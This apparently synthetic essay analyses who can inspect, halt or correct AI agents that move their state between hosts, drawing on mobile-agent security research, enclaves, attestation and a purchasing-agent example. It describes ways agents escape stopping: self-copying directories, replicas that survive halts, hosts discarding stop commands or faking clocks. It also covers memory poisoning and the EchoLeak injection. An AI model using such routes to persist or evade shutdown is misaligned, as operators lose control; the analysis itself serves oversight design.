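# Control and shutdown of AI agents that carry their own state across hosts

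## What a portable agent is and who has power over it

A portable agent is an AI agent whose state an operator can move from one computer to another, where it continues as the same agent. It consists of a language model and a harness, the software that feeds the model its input and carries out the actions the model requests, such as sending a message or running a command. Moving the agent means moving its state, which consists of a record of its identity, its memory, instructions and unfinished tasks, and often its credentials, the keys and tokens that let it log in to other services. "Host" means both the computer an agent runs on and whoever controls that computer. The operator is the party that deployed the agent and answers for what it does.

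When the same company operates and hosts an agent, controlling it is ordinary system administration. Once the agent runs on someone else's machine, the ability to inspect it, stop it or change its behavior is split among several parties. Computer scientists faced an earlier version of this problem in the 1990s, when they built programs called mobile agents.

### Mobile agents

*Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a report for the US standards institute NIST, describes a mobile agent as a program that can suspend itself on one host, transfer to another and resume there. The agent carries up to three things: its code; its data, such as the prices a shopping program has collected so far; and its execution state, which is its exact position in the program (the program counter) and the stack of procedure calls still waiting to finish.

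Systems differ in whether they move a program's execution state along with its code. *Is Code Still Moving Around?* (Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna, 2007) uses the term strong mobility when the execution state moves too, so the program resumes where it stopped. Under weak mobility, the code moves, perhaps with some data, and the program has to start again on arrival. Suppose a program has compared twenty of forty price lists when it moves. With strong mobility, it continues with list 21. With weak mobility, it starts from the beginning and skips the first twenty lists only if its programmer made it record that they were done.

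Telescript, which General Magic released in 1994, had strong mobility. Its designer, White, explains in *Mobile Agent White Paper* (1996) that an agent traveled by executing a single instruction, "go", with a ticket naming the destination. If the trip succeeded, the agent's next instruction ran on the new machine. Aglets, a later and more popular system from IBM in Japan, used Java and had weak mobility, so the values of an agent's variables traveled but its program counter and stack did not.

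Telescript controlled each agent through permits it carried, which could cap its lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and the amount of computation it used. Permits could come from the person or organization the agent represented, the "place" it was visiting, and the operator of the surrounding group of computers. The agent could do only what all three permits allowed, and the system destroyed an agent that exceeded a quantitative limit. An agent that created other agents had to share its allowance with them. These controls relied on each host running General Magic's software faithfully.

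### Why mobile agents faded and why the question came back

Carzaniga and colleagues recount that a census listed 72 mobile-agent systems by 2000, about one new system a month since 1994. Almost nobody used them. The standard applications were searching for information and shopping, but in both, the promised savings in network traffic often failed to appear because an agent that gathers results grows at every stop. Search engines took over the searching. Web pages that download small programs into the browser supplied most of the flexibility of mobile agents without moving a running program. Mobile agents did have real advantages in network management, where an agent can inspect many devices and return with a single number, but established products already held that market. In *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research*, Kotz, Gray and Rus (2002) concluded that the field should turn to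 mobile code in general, and the main conference on mobile agents met for the last time that year.

Control and security problems were a large part of why mobile agents failed. *Mobile Agents* (Vigna, 2004) lists ten reasons, including that a hostile host can rewrite an agent, that an agent cannot keep a secret it has to use on a remote machine, and that a mobile agent looks much like a worm, a malicious program that copies itself across networks. Carzaniga and colleagues also ask how to update an agent running "in the wild" at an unknown location, a question nobody had answered well. With ordinary client-server software, an administrator can work out in advance what runs where.

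*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes a class of long-running personal agents, built on language models, that reached mainstream use in early 2026, led by the open-source OpenClaw. These agents keep their identity, memory and access to tools between sessions, and people talk to them through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Slack.

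OpenClaw keeps much of its state in ordinary text files: SOUL.md for the persona, AGENTS.md for rules of behavior and MEMORY.md for long-term knowledge. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of agent systems, reports that API keys and login tokens are also stored in plain text, in a configuration file on the host. Version 2.0 moved the sessions into SQLite, a common database format (Pogorelec, August 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*). To move an agent, a user stops it and copies the whole state directory to the new machine. OpenClaw's migration guide warns that this directory contains keys, tokens and the logins for messaging channels. Because these are copied too, the agent's chat accounts keep working after the move without a new login. When OCM, a tool for managing OpenClaw installations, imports an agent, it keeps settings, logins, sessions and logs, and deletes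 only the traces of the running process, such as lock files and open sockets. Moving an agent's stored state without its running process is called weak mobility in the older vocabulary.

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates moving agents between machines in homes, laboratories and factories. The system moved a counting agent from a laptop to a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, and the count continued from where it had stopped. The software stops the agent, sends its state to the new machine and keeps the old copy until the new machine confirms that the agent has started. A central machine supplies the program code for every restart and never accepts code back from the machine the agent is leaving. An open camera connection cannot be transferred, so it blocks the move unless the operator overrides the block.

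Some of Vigna's ten reasons are weaker now. He objected that mobile agents lacked a shared language with the systems they visited, but a language model can read notes in plain English whichever program wrote them. The motive for moving has also changed. Telescript agents traveled to be near data, while a personal agent moves because its owner wants it on a server that stays on overnight or wants to leave a provider. Vigna's security reasons still largely apply. In the systems above, a person orders the move, but an OpenClaw agent with command-line access could copy its own directory with one command.

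### What moves and what stays behind

If the model, the machine and the chat app can all change, it is not obvious what makes the agent on the new host the same one. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, answer by splitting a running agent in two. The persistent part at time $t$ is

$$P_t = (I_t, M_t, B_t),$$

where $I$ is the identity record, $M$ is the private memory together with unfinished work, and $B$ is the "body": code, prompts, tools and policies, all under version control. The replaceable part is

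$$E_t = (R_t, H_t, D_t),$$

the model that does the reasoning, the harness, and the host. Chat accounts and other points of contact form a separate set, also replaceable. The running agent is $P$ installed on some $E$. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of OpenClaw, arrives at nearly the same division from the files alone: *Your Agent, Their Asset* sorts them into capability, identity and knowledge.

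Migration, on this account, means replacing some of $E$ or the points of contact while $P$ continues. The operator stops the agent, saves its state as a checkpoint and starts it elsewhere from that checkpoint. Zhao and Zhao distinguish migration from a restart, which recreates the process in the same surroundings; replication, which starts one checkpoint in two places at once; and a fork, which creates a new agent with its own identity and private memory. They treat a fresh harness session as normal after a move. The agent rebuilds its working context from its files and loses anything from the old conversation that was not saved. Their tests do not cover moving a model call that is still in progress.

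This definition creates a problem when the directory is copied to two servers, because both copies have the same name, memories and identifier, and nothing in the files shows which is the rightful successor. Zhao and Zhao therefore make continuity depend on lineage and authority as well as content, and their migration protocol exists largely to settle which copy may act.

Credentials fit the scheme less neatly, and developers handle them in different ways. Copying an OpenClaw directory copies the keys too. Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw* describes a tool that imports an OpenClaw agent into the rival harness Hermes and copies API keys only when the user explicitly asks. NVIDIA's *How do I upgrade an AI coding agent's sandbox* (2026) describes a rebuild command that strips credentials from the backup. This matters a good deal for control, because a stray checkpoint with working keys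 can start up and act, while one without keys is a privacy problem.

There is also evidence that the choice of model affects how an agent behaves, even when its persona and memory stay the same. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open-weight models the same persona and memory, put them through workplace scenarios in 12 regulated fields, and pressed them to break the rules. Gemma chose the compliant option in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Chance variation could explain the gap between DeepSeek and GLM, but not Gemma's lead over either. When asked beforehand, all three models promised strong compliance in every run. The persona and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but barely changed that of the other two.

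These differences are small and come from a single multiple-choice benchmark, and the one between Gemma and DeepSeek is barely statistically significant. Still, an agent may behave differently after an operator moves its files intact onto another model, and asking the agent whether it will follow the rules is not enough to show that it will.

### A purchasing agent on three hosts

Suppose a manufacturer deploys an agent to buy spare parts. The manufacturer is the operator, and the user is the purchasing employee the agent works for. The agent starts on a company laptop, moves to a rented server so that it can work overnight, and then moves to a supplier's server, where it can query the stock system directly.

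The agent carries a memory file with past prices, a list of approved suppliers and the most the company will pay for each part. It also carries a key to a hosted model, which runs on the model provider's computers and which the agent calls over the network. An access token, valid for one hour, lets it place orders in the company's name on a purchasing platform. Before leaving the rented server, the agent started a sub-agent, a second agent with a narrower job, to collect quotes from other suppliers. The sub-agent is still running there with its own copy of the model key.

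Shopping was a common example in the 1990s as well. White's paper includes the program for an agent that travels to a warehouse, waits for a price to fall and returns home to report, reserving a tenth of its time and computing allowance for the return trip. Jansen and Karygiannis suggest that the traveling agent should only browse, while a stationary agent on a trusted machine completes the sale and signs for it. The manufacturer does not follow that advice, since its token lets the traveling agent place orders itself.

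### Inspecting, halting and correcting

The first of three distinct powers over such an agent is inspection, which means reading its state and seeing what it is doing. Inspecting an unsealed agent, one whose files and memory are not protected from the host, takes little more than access to the machine. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, describes text files and a database on the local disk that hold the agent's memory. The host can also watch every instruction the agent executes, as Jansen and Karygiannis point out.

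Halting an agent means making it stop acting and stay stopped, which can take more than ending a process. Wactorz is designed to run agents for months unattended, so it restarts them after a crash or reboot. On such a system, an agent may return after an administrator kills its process. Ending one process also doesn't stop a sub-agent or a second copy running elsewhere.

Correction changes how an agent behaves while leaving it running, usually through an edit to its memory, instructions or code. The edit may not take effect immediately. Hermes, for instance, applies imported memories only in new sessions, so a corrected file may not affect the current conversation. Correction is technically the same operation as tampering, since anyone who can write to MEMORY.md can repair a false entry or plant one.

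The table sets out who holds which power over an ordinary, unsealed agent that uses a hosted model.

| Party | Inspect | Halt | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Everything on its own machines; elsewhere, what the host or the agent sends back | Ends processes on its own machines; elsewhere, asks the host, messages the agent or withdraws credentials it controls | Edits files on its own machines; elsewhere, only through messages the agent receives and follows |
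| User | The conversation and its results | A stop request in chat, if the harness obeys it; withdrawal of access to the user's own accounts | New instructions in chat |
| Host | Files, working memory, keys and every action | Ends any process on that machine, but no copy elsewhere | Rewrites code, memory, instructions or the results of actions |
| Model provider | The text of each call to the model | Refuses calls; the harness keeps running and may turn to another model | Changes the model or its settings, but has no direct access to stored files |
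| Service that accepts the agent's requests | The requests it receives | Refuses requests, at that service only | Nothing beyond what its replies bring about |

The model provider has access to more of the agent's state than it may seem. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw puts the contents of its workspace files into the model's input on every turn, up to a size limit, so the provider receives the agent's persona, rules and long-term memory. Policy and contract determine whether it keeps or reads them.

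Whoever controls the host can usually override an agent's built-in safeguards. OpenClaw can hold a risky action until a person approves it, but the harness enforces that check, and whoever controls the machine controls the harness. The approval setting can also change when an agent moves to another harness. Nous Research's import tool turns OpenClaw's approval mode "always" into "manual" and "auto" into "off". Zhao and Zhao exclude from their guarantees any copy that runs outside the arrangement with usable credentials. They write that stopping such a copy requires enforcement by the provider, withdrawal of the credentials or an outside authority that decides which copy may act.

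Suppose the purchasing platform issued the token at 10:00 and the agent reached the supplier's server at 10:05. At 10:20 the manufacturer discovers that the price limit in the memory file is ten times too high. It can correct the file on the laptop, but the agent no longer uses that copy. It can log in to the rented server and end the sub-agent, if somebody remembers that the sub-agent exists. The agent itself is running on the supplier's server. The supplier could end it in seconds, but can also read the price limit and stands to profit from the error. The manufacturer can message the agent, but the message will reach it only if the harness passes it on. It can also ask the model provider to cancel the key, which would cut off both the agent and the sub-agent unless the harness can switch to another model. Unless the purchasing platform revokes the token, it stays valid until 11:00.

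## What a host can do to an agent, and how far an agent can be sealed against it

The supplier in this example has so much power over the manufacturer's agent because it runs the agent. A computer can execute a program only if it has the program's instructions and data, so whoever controls the computer can read, change or copy them, or decline to run the program. Researchers on mobile agents called this the malicious host problem. It can arise even when the host isn't a criminal, as with a supplier that stands to gain from a wrong price limit.

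### Attacks on an unsealed agent

Jansen and Karygiannis distinguish four threats from a host to a visiting agent. A host can masquerade as a trusted host. It can deny service by delaying the agent, ignoring its requests or ending it without notice. It can eavesdrop, and it can alter the agent's code, state or data. They list copying and replaying an agent as attacks by an outsider who intercepts it in transit, but a host can do both more easily because it already has the agent on its disk. *A Framework to Protect Mobile Agents by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 2000) lists twelve areas of attack, including false answers to system calls, which are the requests a program makes to its host for things such as a file, a random number or the current time.

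A supplier hosting the purchasing agent can read its plain-text files with almost no effort. Besides the price limits, the supplier gets the key to the hosted model, which it can use for its own work at the manufacturer's expense. Encrypting the agent's messages would not hide everything, because the host can still infer things from the pattern of traffic. In an example from Jansen and Karygiannis, a host that sees an agent contact a travel agent can guess that the agent's owner will soon be away from home, and could sell that guess to a suitcase maker or a burglar. Similarly, the supplier can see which of its competitors the purchasing agent contacts.

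Alteration used to take some skill. Jansen and Karygiannis point out that turning a "sell" message into a "buy" message is harder than garbling it. With a language-model agent, the supplier can type a sentence into the memory file, such as a note that the purchasing department has approved a higher price. If the agent moves to another host, the false note goes with it. The supplier can also falsify what the agent learns from outside without touching its files. It controls the harness, so it can rewrite the text that goes to the model or the reply that comes back. If it rewrites the reply, the agent will place orders based on reasoning that no model produced.

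A copy of the agent has the same access token as the original, so the purchasing platform has no obvious way to tell them apart. A cruder attack is replay, in which the host records an order and sends it again. Unless the platform checks for duplicates, the manufacturer buys the same parts several times. The host can also refuse to run the agent, or run it so slowly that an offer elsewhere expires.

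### What seemed impossible in 1996

*Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) sorted the security goals for mobile agent systems into those that were impossible, those that were easy, and those that would take new techniques. It classed many as impossible. A sender cannot check that nobody has tampered with the interpreter, the host software that executes the agent. The host will not let outsiders inspect its memory, it could have rigged any checking program that runs on the same machine, and test agents would miss tampering that affects only rare but important cases. A sender also cannot force the host to run the agent correctly, run it to the end or send it to the right destination. Usually the sender cannot check the result either, because it sent the agent to get an answer it did not already have.

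An agent also cannot hide its code from the host that runs it, because the interpreter has to read the code to execute it. Encrypting the code is therefore pointless, as is encrypting any data the agent will need on a host its sender distrusts. An agent cannot carry a usable key because someone will read it, and without such keys no one can reliably distinguish an agent from its clone.

Ordinary cryptography already met the easy goals. An author can sign the code so that changes to it can be detected, and two honest hosts can encrypt an agent while it travels between them. An agent can also encrypt data so that only its sender can read it, provided the agent will not need that data again before it returns to the sender.

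Farmer and colleagues give the example of an agent that compares fares at two competing airlines. The second airline can raise the first one's fare in the agent's memory, or make its program jump to the branch that books with the second airline. If the second airline is cheaper, the first can change the number of seats from two to 100, so that the agent fills its rival's plane with bookings and later customers have to book with the first airline. Farmer and colleagues conclude that the agent should make its important decisions on a neutral host, and that its sender should cryptographically seal the parts of its state that never change, such as the number of seats.

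The second rule protects less of a language-model agent than it did of a program from 1996. A signature works for things that stay fixed, but much of what determines the behavior of an agent like OpenClaw is in memory and instructions that the agent or its user rewrites every day. The manufacturer cannot sign a note that the agent has yet to write. Detecting changes to the memory and instructions is a separate problem.

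Farmer and colleagues allowed one exception in a footnote. The sender can make sure that a valid version of the program is running if it has some assurance about the host's hardware and operating system. Today's enclaves depend on that exception. Before enclaves existed, researchers tried to protect agents with software alone.

### Encrypting the function

Sander and Tschudin (1998), in *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, challenged the general belief that code needs special hardware to keep its computation private. They proposed encrypting the function that the agent computes. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle (2003), in *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?*, describe the steps. The user encrypts a function $f$ and sends the host a program for the encrypted version, $E(f)$. The host runs that program on its own input $x$ and returns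 an encrypted result, which only the user can decrypt to get $f(x)$.

A small example shows how a host can compute something it cannot read. Suppose the manufacturer scores offers with the secret formula $f(x) = 3x + 2$, where $x$ is the delivery time in days. It uses the Paillier scheme, a method of encryption with two convenient properties, which the lecture slides *homomorphic encryption* list: multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the numbers inside them, and raising an encrypted number to the power $k$ multiplies the number inside by $k$. To encrypt a number $m$, the manufacturer picks a random number $r$ and computes

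$$E(m) = (1+n)^m \, r^n \bmod n^2.$$

Here $n$ is public and is the product of two secret primes. Real keys have hundreds of digits, but take $n = 3 \times 5 = 15$, so that $n^2 = 225$. With $r = 2$, the number 3 becomes 53. With $r = 7$, the number 2 becomes 58. The agent carries 53 and 58 to the supplier, whose delivery time is four days. The supplier's computer calculates

$$53^4 \times 58 \bmod 225 = 148.$$

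The supplier knows that it put in 4 and got 148, and neither number reveals the formula to anyone who cannot factor $n$. The manufacturer can factor it. From the primes it derives a secret number, $\lambda = 4$, and uses it to decrypt:

$$148^4 \bmod 225 = 166, \qquad \frac{166-1}{15} = 11, \qquad 11 \times 4 \bmod 15 = 14.$$

The last step multiplies by the inverse of $\lambda$ modulo 15, which here is also 4. The result is $3 \times 4 + 2$.

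The protection disappears if the host can see decrypted results. A supplier that learned $f(0) = 2$ and $f(1) = 5$ would have the whole formula after two runs. In *Cryptographic security for mobile code*, Algesheimer and colleagues (2001) argue more generally that encrypted functions work only if the originator alone learns the result. Otherwise the host can keep running the code on new inputs until it understands the function or gets an answer it likes. They conclude that an agent whose results the host may see needs at least a minimally trusted third party, and propose an independent online service that carries out part of the computation without learning what the computation is about.

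According to Hohl, the method in 2000 was also limited to rational polynomial functions, and nobody had implemented it. Jansen and Karygiannis add that it does not stop a host from replaying the agent or refusing to run it. Fully homomorphic encryption, which can run any program on encrypted data, has since removed the restriction to polynomials. However, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of this and related methods at two to four orders of magnitude, which makes them impractical for interactive use of large models. At that rate, a model reply that normally takes ten seconds would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. A faster version would still face the objection from Algesheimer and colleagues, because a purchasing agent has to produce orders that the supplier can read.

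One descendant of the idea does fit purchasing. If the hidden function is a signature routine, the host cannot extract the signing key, but it might still use the routine to sign whatever it wants. Sander and Tschudin therefore proposed "undetachable" signatures, which fasten the signing step to the conditions under which the user agrees to sign. Claessens and colleagues describe a version that uses RSA, a common signature scheme with a public modulus $n$ and a private exponent $d$. The manufacturer hashes its identity and its requirements, say "valves, at most €40 each", into a number $h$. It then computes $k = h^d \bmod n$ at home and gives the agent $h$ and $k$ but not $d$. At the supplier's server, the identities of both parties and the supplier's bid are hashed into a number $x$, and the host calculates

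$$m = h^x \bmod n, \qquad s = k^x \bmod n.$$

Because $k^x = (h^d)^x = (h^x)^d$, the number $s$ is a valid signature on $m$, even though the private key never left the manufacturer. Every signature the host can make this way includes the €40 limit. The host can still bid €39.99. If the manufacturer wrote €400 by mistake, the signature binds the manufacturer to that limit.

Claessens and colleagues also suggest splitting the signing secret among several agents on different hosts, so that, for instance, any three of five agents can complete a purchase together. One dishonest host then learns too little to sign alone. The scheme fails if enough hosts collude.

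### Scrambling the code

A less demanding approach is to leave the program unencrypted but make it very hard to understand. Hohl proposed this in 1998 as time-limited blackbox protection. The sender scrambles the agent's code before each trip and gives the agent an expiry date. An analyst will eventually work out what the code does, but by then the agent and its data are no longer valid. The main advantage over encrypted functions was that this method works on any program.

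Hohl acknowledged that nobody knew whether any scrambling technique was hard enough to undo, or whether a safe expiry date could be calculated. Jansen and Karygiannis considered the second problem serious, since without a minimum time for reverse engineering the expiry date is a guess. The purchasing agent's token is still valid for 55 minutes when the agent reaches the supplier's server, so the scrambling has to hold that long against an opponent that can copy the agent any number of times and analyze the copies in parallel. Hohl had a human attacker in mind, but a host can now use language models as well, which presumably shortens any interval that looked safe in 1998.

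Scrambled program code still runs, but a language model has to be able to understand the notes an agent keeps as its memory. A host that controls the harness can therefore read those notes just before they go to the model.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first presented in 2001, that no compiler can perfectly scramble every program. They define an obfuscator as a compiler that turns a program $P$ into a program $O(P)$ that computes the same function. $O(P)$ must also be a "virtual black box", which means that anything someone can efficiently work out from $O(P)$, they could also have worked out by feeding inputs to $P$ and looking at the outputs.

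The proof uses the fact that anyone who has a program, however scrambled, can give it to another program as input. It starts with two secret numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. One program, $C$, returns $\beta$ when its input is $\alpha$ and returns 0 for everything else. A second program, $D$, takes a program as input, runs it on $\alpha$, and outputs 1 if the answer is $\beta$. Anyone who holds scrambled versions of both can feed $C$ to $D$ and see a 1. Someone who can only send inputs to $C$ and read the outputs can't distinguish it from a program that always returns 0, unless they happen to guess $\alpha$. The scrambled code therefore reveals something that black-box access would not. Barak and colleagues then combine the two programs into one.

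Barak and colleagues also construct signature schemes that are secure by the usual definitions but whose secret key can be computed from any program that signs with it. This rules out a general method for sealing a signing key into an agent's code, though it doesn't rule out a method that works for a particular signature scheme. They call their counterexamples somewhat contrived and suggest two weaker definitions of obfuscation that their proof leaves open.

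One of these, indistinguishability obfuscation, turned out to be achievable. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers published a first candidate in 2013, and in 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai built one from well-studied assumptions. This was a major theoretical result, but the constructions were far too slow for ordinary software. The guarantee is also of limited use to an agent, because it does not ensure that a key inside the program stays secret. Even if an agent were a perfect black box, a host could still start it repeatedly, choose its inputs or switch it off.

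### Trusted hardware and attestation

The remaining option was to put a small machine that the host does not control inside the host's computer. Claessens and colleagues describe secure coprocessors and smart cards that receive encrypted code, decrypt it internally and keep the keys from the host. They thought the hardware too expensive for many applications. Hohl observed in 2000 that no manufacturer made suitable devices, because no commercial application created demand for them.

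Cloud computing later created that demand, since companies wanted to process confidential data on rented servers. Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia now build the protection into their processors. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a program in an enclave as protected from the operating system, the hypervisor that manages a server's virtual machines, and even the hardware's owner. In a 2025 industry survey that Forough and colleagues cite, 18% of organizations used such protection in production and another 57% were testing it.

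The products differ in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX protects a selected part of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP enclose an entire virtual machine, so an operator can put an existing agent inside without rewriting it, but then has to trust everything else in that virtual machine. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor's memory, which matters if the language model itself runs on the host.

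Attestation lets a distant operator check that an enclave is real. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code it has loaded, known as the measurement. The operator sends a random number, and the hardware replies with a signed statement containing the measurement, the processor's firmware version and the random number. Including the random number proves that the statement is new. The operator checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the hash of the code it expected. It sends the agent's memory and keys only after both checks succeed. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the result as proof of which program is running, given to a verifier who cannot inspect the machine.

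Enclaves reverse several of Farmer and colleagues' conclusions. A sender can authenticate the interpreter, and an agent can carry a key. If each enclave generates its own private key when it starts, two copies of an agent can also be told apart. But the host can still refuse to execute the agent, and can often give it false answers to system calls. In Hohl's analysis, both kinds of attack seemed impossible to prevent even if the agent were a perfect black box. A host can also try to restart an enclave from an old saved state, which is mainly a problem for migration.

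Attestation also identifies an agent's code without showing that the code will behave well, and a language-model agent's behavior depends on text that arrives after the measurement. Forough and colleagues mention EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Had the software been running in an enclave, its attestation would still have been correct, because the exploit did not change the code.

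An enclave also doesn't protect the components outside it. If the agent calls a hosted model, the text of every call leaves the enclave, and the provider can read it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) argues that a company relying on an agent's output also has to verify which model produced it, which tools the agent used and which other agents took part. *AI Identity* points to SVIP, a technique for proving that a particular model produced a particular output, as a partial answer. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues more broadly that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough for governance.

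A host's owner can also attack the hardware directly. In 2025, researchers published several physical attacks that extract secrets from current enclaves. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to prevent such attacks, so protection depends on locked rooms and trustworthy staff. That is reasonable when the host is a large cloud company and the feared attacker is another customer or a hacker. It is less reassuring for the manufacturer, whose agent runs on a server in the supplier's building, because attestation can show that the processor is genuine but not who can open the case.

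### MVVM, a sandbox in both directions

A sealed agent is also a risk to its host, which is running a stranger's program that it cannot read. Forough and colleagues cite tests in which more than 75% of malicious shell commands succeeded against agents that ran without isolation. *MVVM* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed to protect the host and the agent from each other. The agent runs in an enclave, where the host cannot read its prompts, conversation history or intermediate results. Within the enclave, it runs as WebAssembly, a portable program format that limits it to the files, network connections and other resources it has been explicitly granted.

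MVVM has strong mobility, which Telescript had and most later systems dropped. The compiler marks points in the program where its exact position and variables can be saved, and the agent can resume from such a point on a different type of processor. Before any state moves, the two enclaves attest to each other. They put their signed statements in the certificates that set up the encrypted connection, so a dishonest host cannot pass off another machine's statement as its own. Each side checks the other's measurement against an approved list and normally rejects a statement more than five minutes old. The agent's state then travels encrypted with keys tied to the two enclaves.

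The measurement covers the MVVM runtime and its interfaces. Separate integrity checks show whether anyone altered the agent's saved state in transit. Neither would detect a price limit that was already wrong when the agent left its original host.

Yang and colleagues captured memory during migrations and found only encrypted data. Attestation took about 50 milliseconds, and moving a 4-gigabyte agent took about 11 seconds, mostly to send the data over the network. They report that heavy computation took 1.08 times as long as normal with Intel's enclave protection switched on and 1.87 times as long with it off, which is hard to interpret because one would expect the reverse. The security results also depend on the assumption that an attacker who can tap the wiring inside the machine cannot defeat the hardware's memory encryption, and the 2025 attacks put that assumption in doubt.

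For oversight, the most important part of the design is that the host can still stop the agent at any time. Yang and colleagues assume that a hostile host has complete control over scheduling and resources, so it decides when the agent gets processor time and how much. But MVVM is built to survive such interruptions. It keeps replicas of an agent on several machines, and when the network connection failed in tests, a local replica took over within 200 milliseconds. The system cannot easily distinguish a host that halts an agent for doing damage from a host that has crashed. Yang and colleagues describe no stop command for the operator and no key that would authorize one.

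### How sealing changes the three powers

A host can't inspect or correct a sealed agent, and can halt it only crudely. The supplier can no longer read the price limit or edit the memory file, which is what the manufacturer wanted. But if the agent starts probing the supplier's network because of instructions on a malicious web page, the supplier's administrators can't look inside to find out why, or repair it. They can see how much processor time it uses and where its traffic goes, and they can cut it off. An investigator who arrives later will find encrypted memory, whereas an unsealed OpenClaw agent would have left readable files.

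The enclave keeps out everyone, including the operator that sent the agent, except through channels the code provides, so the operator does not automatically gain the powers the host has lost. The code must send reports if the operator wants to read the agent's memory, and accept updates if the operator wants to change its instructions. If an update changes the measured code itself, everyone who checks the measurement has to approve the new measurement.

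Likewise, the operator has its own dependable way to stop the agent only if the attested code includes one and the operator holds the key to it. In a simple version, the operator builds its public key into the code, so that the key is part of the measurement, and the agent shuts down when it receives a stop command signed with the matching private key. No one without the private key can forge the command, and the host cannot remove the check without changing the measurement.

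However, the host carries the agent's messages, so a supplier that profits from the faulty agent can discard the stop command. Having the agent shut itself down at a set time does not fully solve this. Hohl counts the system time among the inputs that an agent gets from its host, and a host that controls the agent's clock can keep it from reaching the shutdown time.

It is safer to make the agent ask its operator for permission before each order. The agent sends the operator a fresh random number and waits for a signed reply containing that number. A host that blocks the messages also stops the orders, and it can't reuse an old reply because the number will be different. However, the agent can no longer act while its operator is unreachable, and working alone overnight was one of the reasons for putting it on a server. An operator could reduce this problem by requiring permission only for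 actions such as payments.

Telescript's permits were an early built-in stop that depended on the host's honesty. Attestation can provide evidence of what software the host is running. It also lets parties other than the operator insist on a stop. A host, a model provider or a purchasing platform could ask for attestation before dealing with an agent and refuse any agent whose measured code has no built-in stop. Someone would first have to check the source code for a stop and confirm that the code produces that measurement.

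The following table shows the powers over a sealed agent whose harness, memory and keys are inside an enclave and whose model runs at an outside provider. It assumes that the enclave's protections work.

| Party | Inspect | Halt | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Only what the attested code reports | A signed stop command, if the code accepts one and the host delivers it; refusal of permission, if the code has to ask; withdrawal of credentials it controls | Only through an update channel in the code |
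| User | The conversation and its results | A stop request in chat, if the harness obeys it; withdrawal of access to the user's own accounts | New instructions in chat |
| Host | Use of processor and memory; timing, volume and destination of traffic | Ends or starves the enclave, or cuts its network connection, on that machine only | No access to code or memory; can still supply false inputs |
| Model provider | The text of each call to the model | Refuses calls; the harness may turn to another model | Changes the model or its settings |
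| Service that accepts the agent's requests | The requests it receives, and the agent's measurement if it asks for attestation | Refuses requests, at that service only | Nothing beyond what its replies bring about |
| Chip maker | Nothing directly | Can stop vouching for a processor, after which careful operators will send it no keys | Nothing |

Sealing the agent hardly changes the rows for the user and the model provider. If the model also moved into the enclave, the table would no longer include the provider, which is one of the few parties outside the host's control that can read the agent's reasoning and refuse to continue.

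Suppose the manufacturer had sealed its purchasing agent before sending it to the supplier. The supplier couldn't read the file, so it wouldn't know that the price limit was wrong. If the agent had to ask before each order, the manufacturer could block the orders by withholding permission. If the code had no such check and no stop command, the manufacturer would have no direct way to stop it. It could ask the supplier to shut down the enclave, but it should avoid explaining why, because the supplier could exploit the error.

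## Checking and correcting the state an agent carries

An operator that cannot stop a host from altering its agent may still be able to detect the change afterwards. Most mobile-agent protocols were designed only to detect such changes. The NIST report by Jansen and Karygiannis describes detection as a deterrent.

Suppose the manufacturer sends an unsealed agent to collect quotes for a valve from three rival suppliers, A, B and C, in that order. A asks €38, B asks €35 and C asks €37. C receives the agent last, so it could win the order by deleting B's quote or raising it by a few euros.

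### Judging the state on arrival

Farmer and colleagues proposed that a host should test an arriving agent's state before giving it any privileges, a method called state appraisal. They give an example in which a changed state makes a harmless program harmful. A security agent travels from its home computer to an untrusted machine, lists the processes running there and returns to report them. It stores the addresses of the two machines as ordinary variables. The untrusted machine swaps the addresses, resets the program to its starting point and sends the agent back. The agent then lists the processes on its home computer and delivers the list to the attacker. The code is unchanged, so its author's signature is still valid.

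The test is a small program called an appraisal function, which travels with the agent. The author signs it together with the rest of the code, so that no host on the way can weaken it unnoticed. According to the NIST report, the agent's owner also writes one, usually to limit costs or liability. In simplified form, let $s$ be the state on arrival, $A(s)$ and $U(s)$ the privileges that the author's and the owner's functions allow, and $P$ the privileges that the host's own policy allows. The agent receives

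$$G(s) = A(s) \cap U(s) \cap P.$$

The manufacturer's function might give the agent no permissions if the number of valves differs from the signed order, and let it only read price lists if its price limit is above €40. An agent with a mistaken limit of €400 would then lose its right to place orders.

An appraisal function checks an agent's state but not how that state was produced. *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 1999) gives the example of an agent that keeps only the lowest price so far. If host C changes "B, €35" to "B, €39", no rule can find a contradiction, because the agent has already discarded the other prices. The receiving host also runs the check itself. It has good reason to do so to protect itself from a corrupted agent, but a host that intends to corrupt the agent can skip the check.

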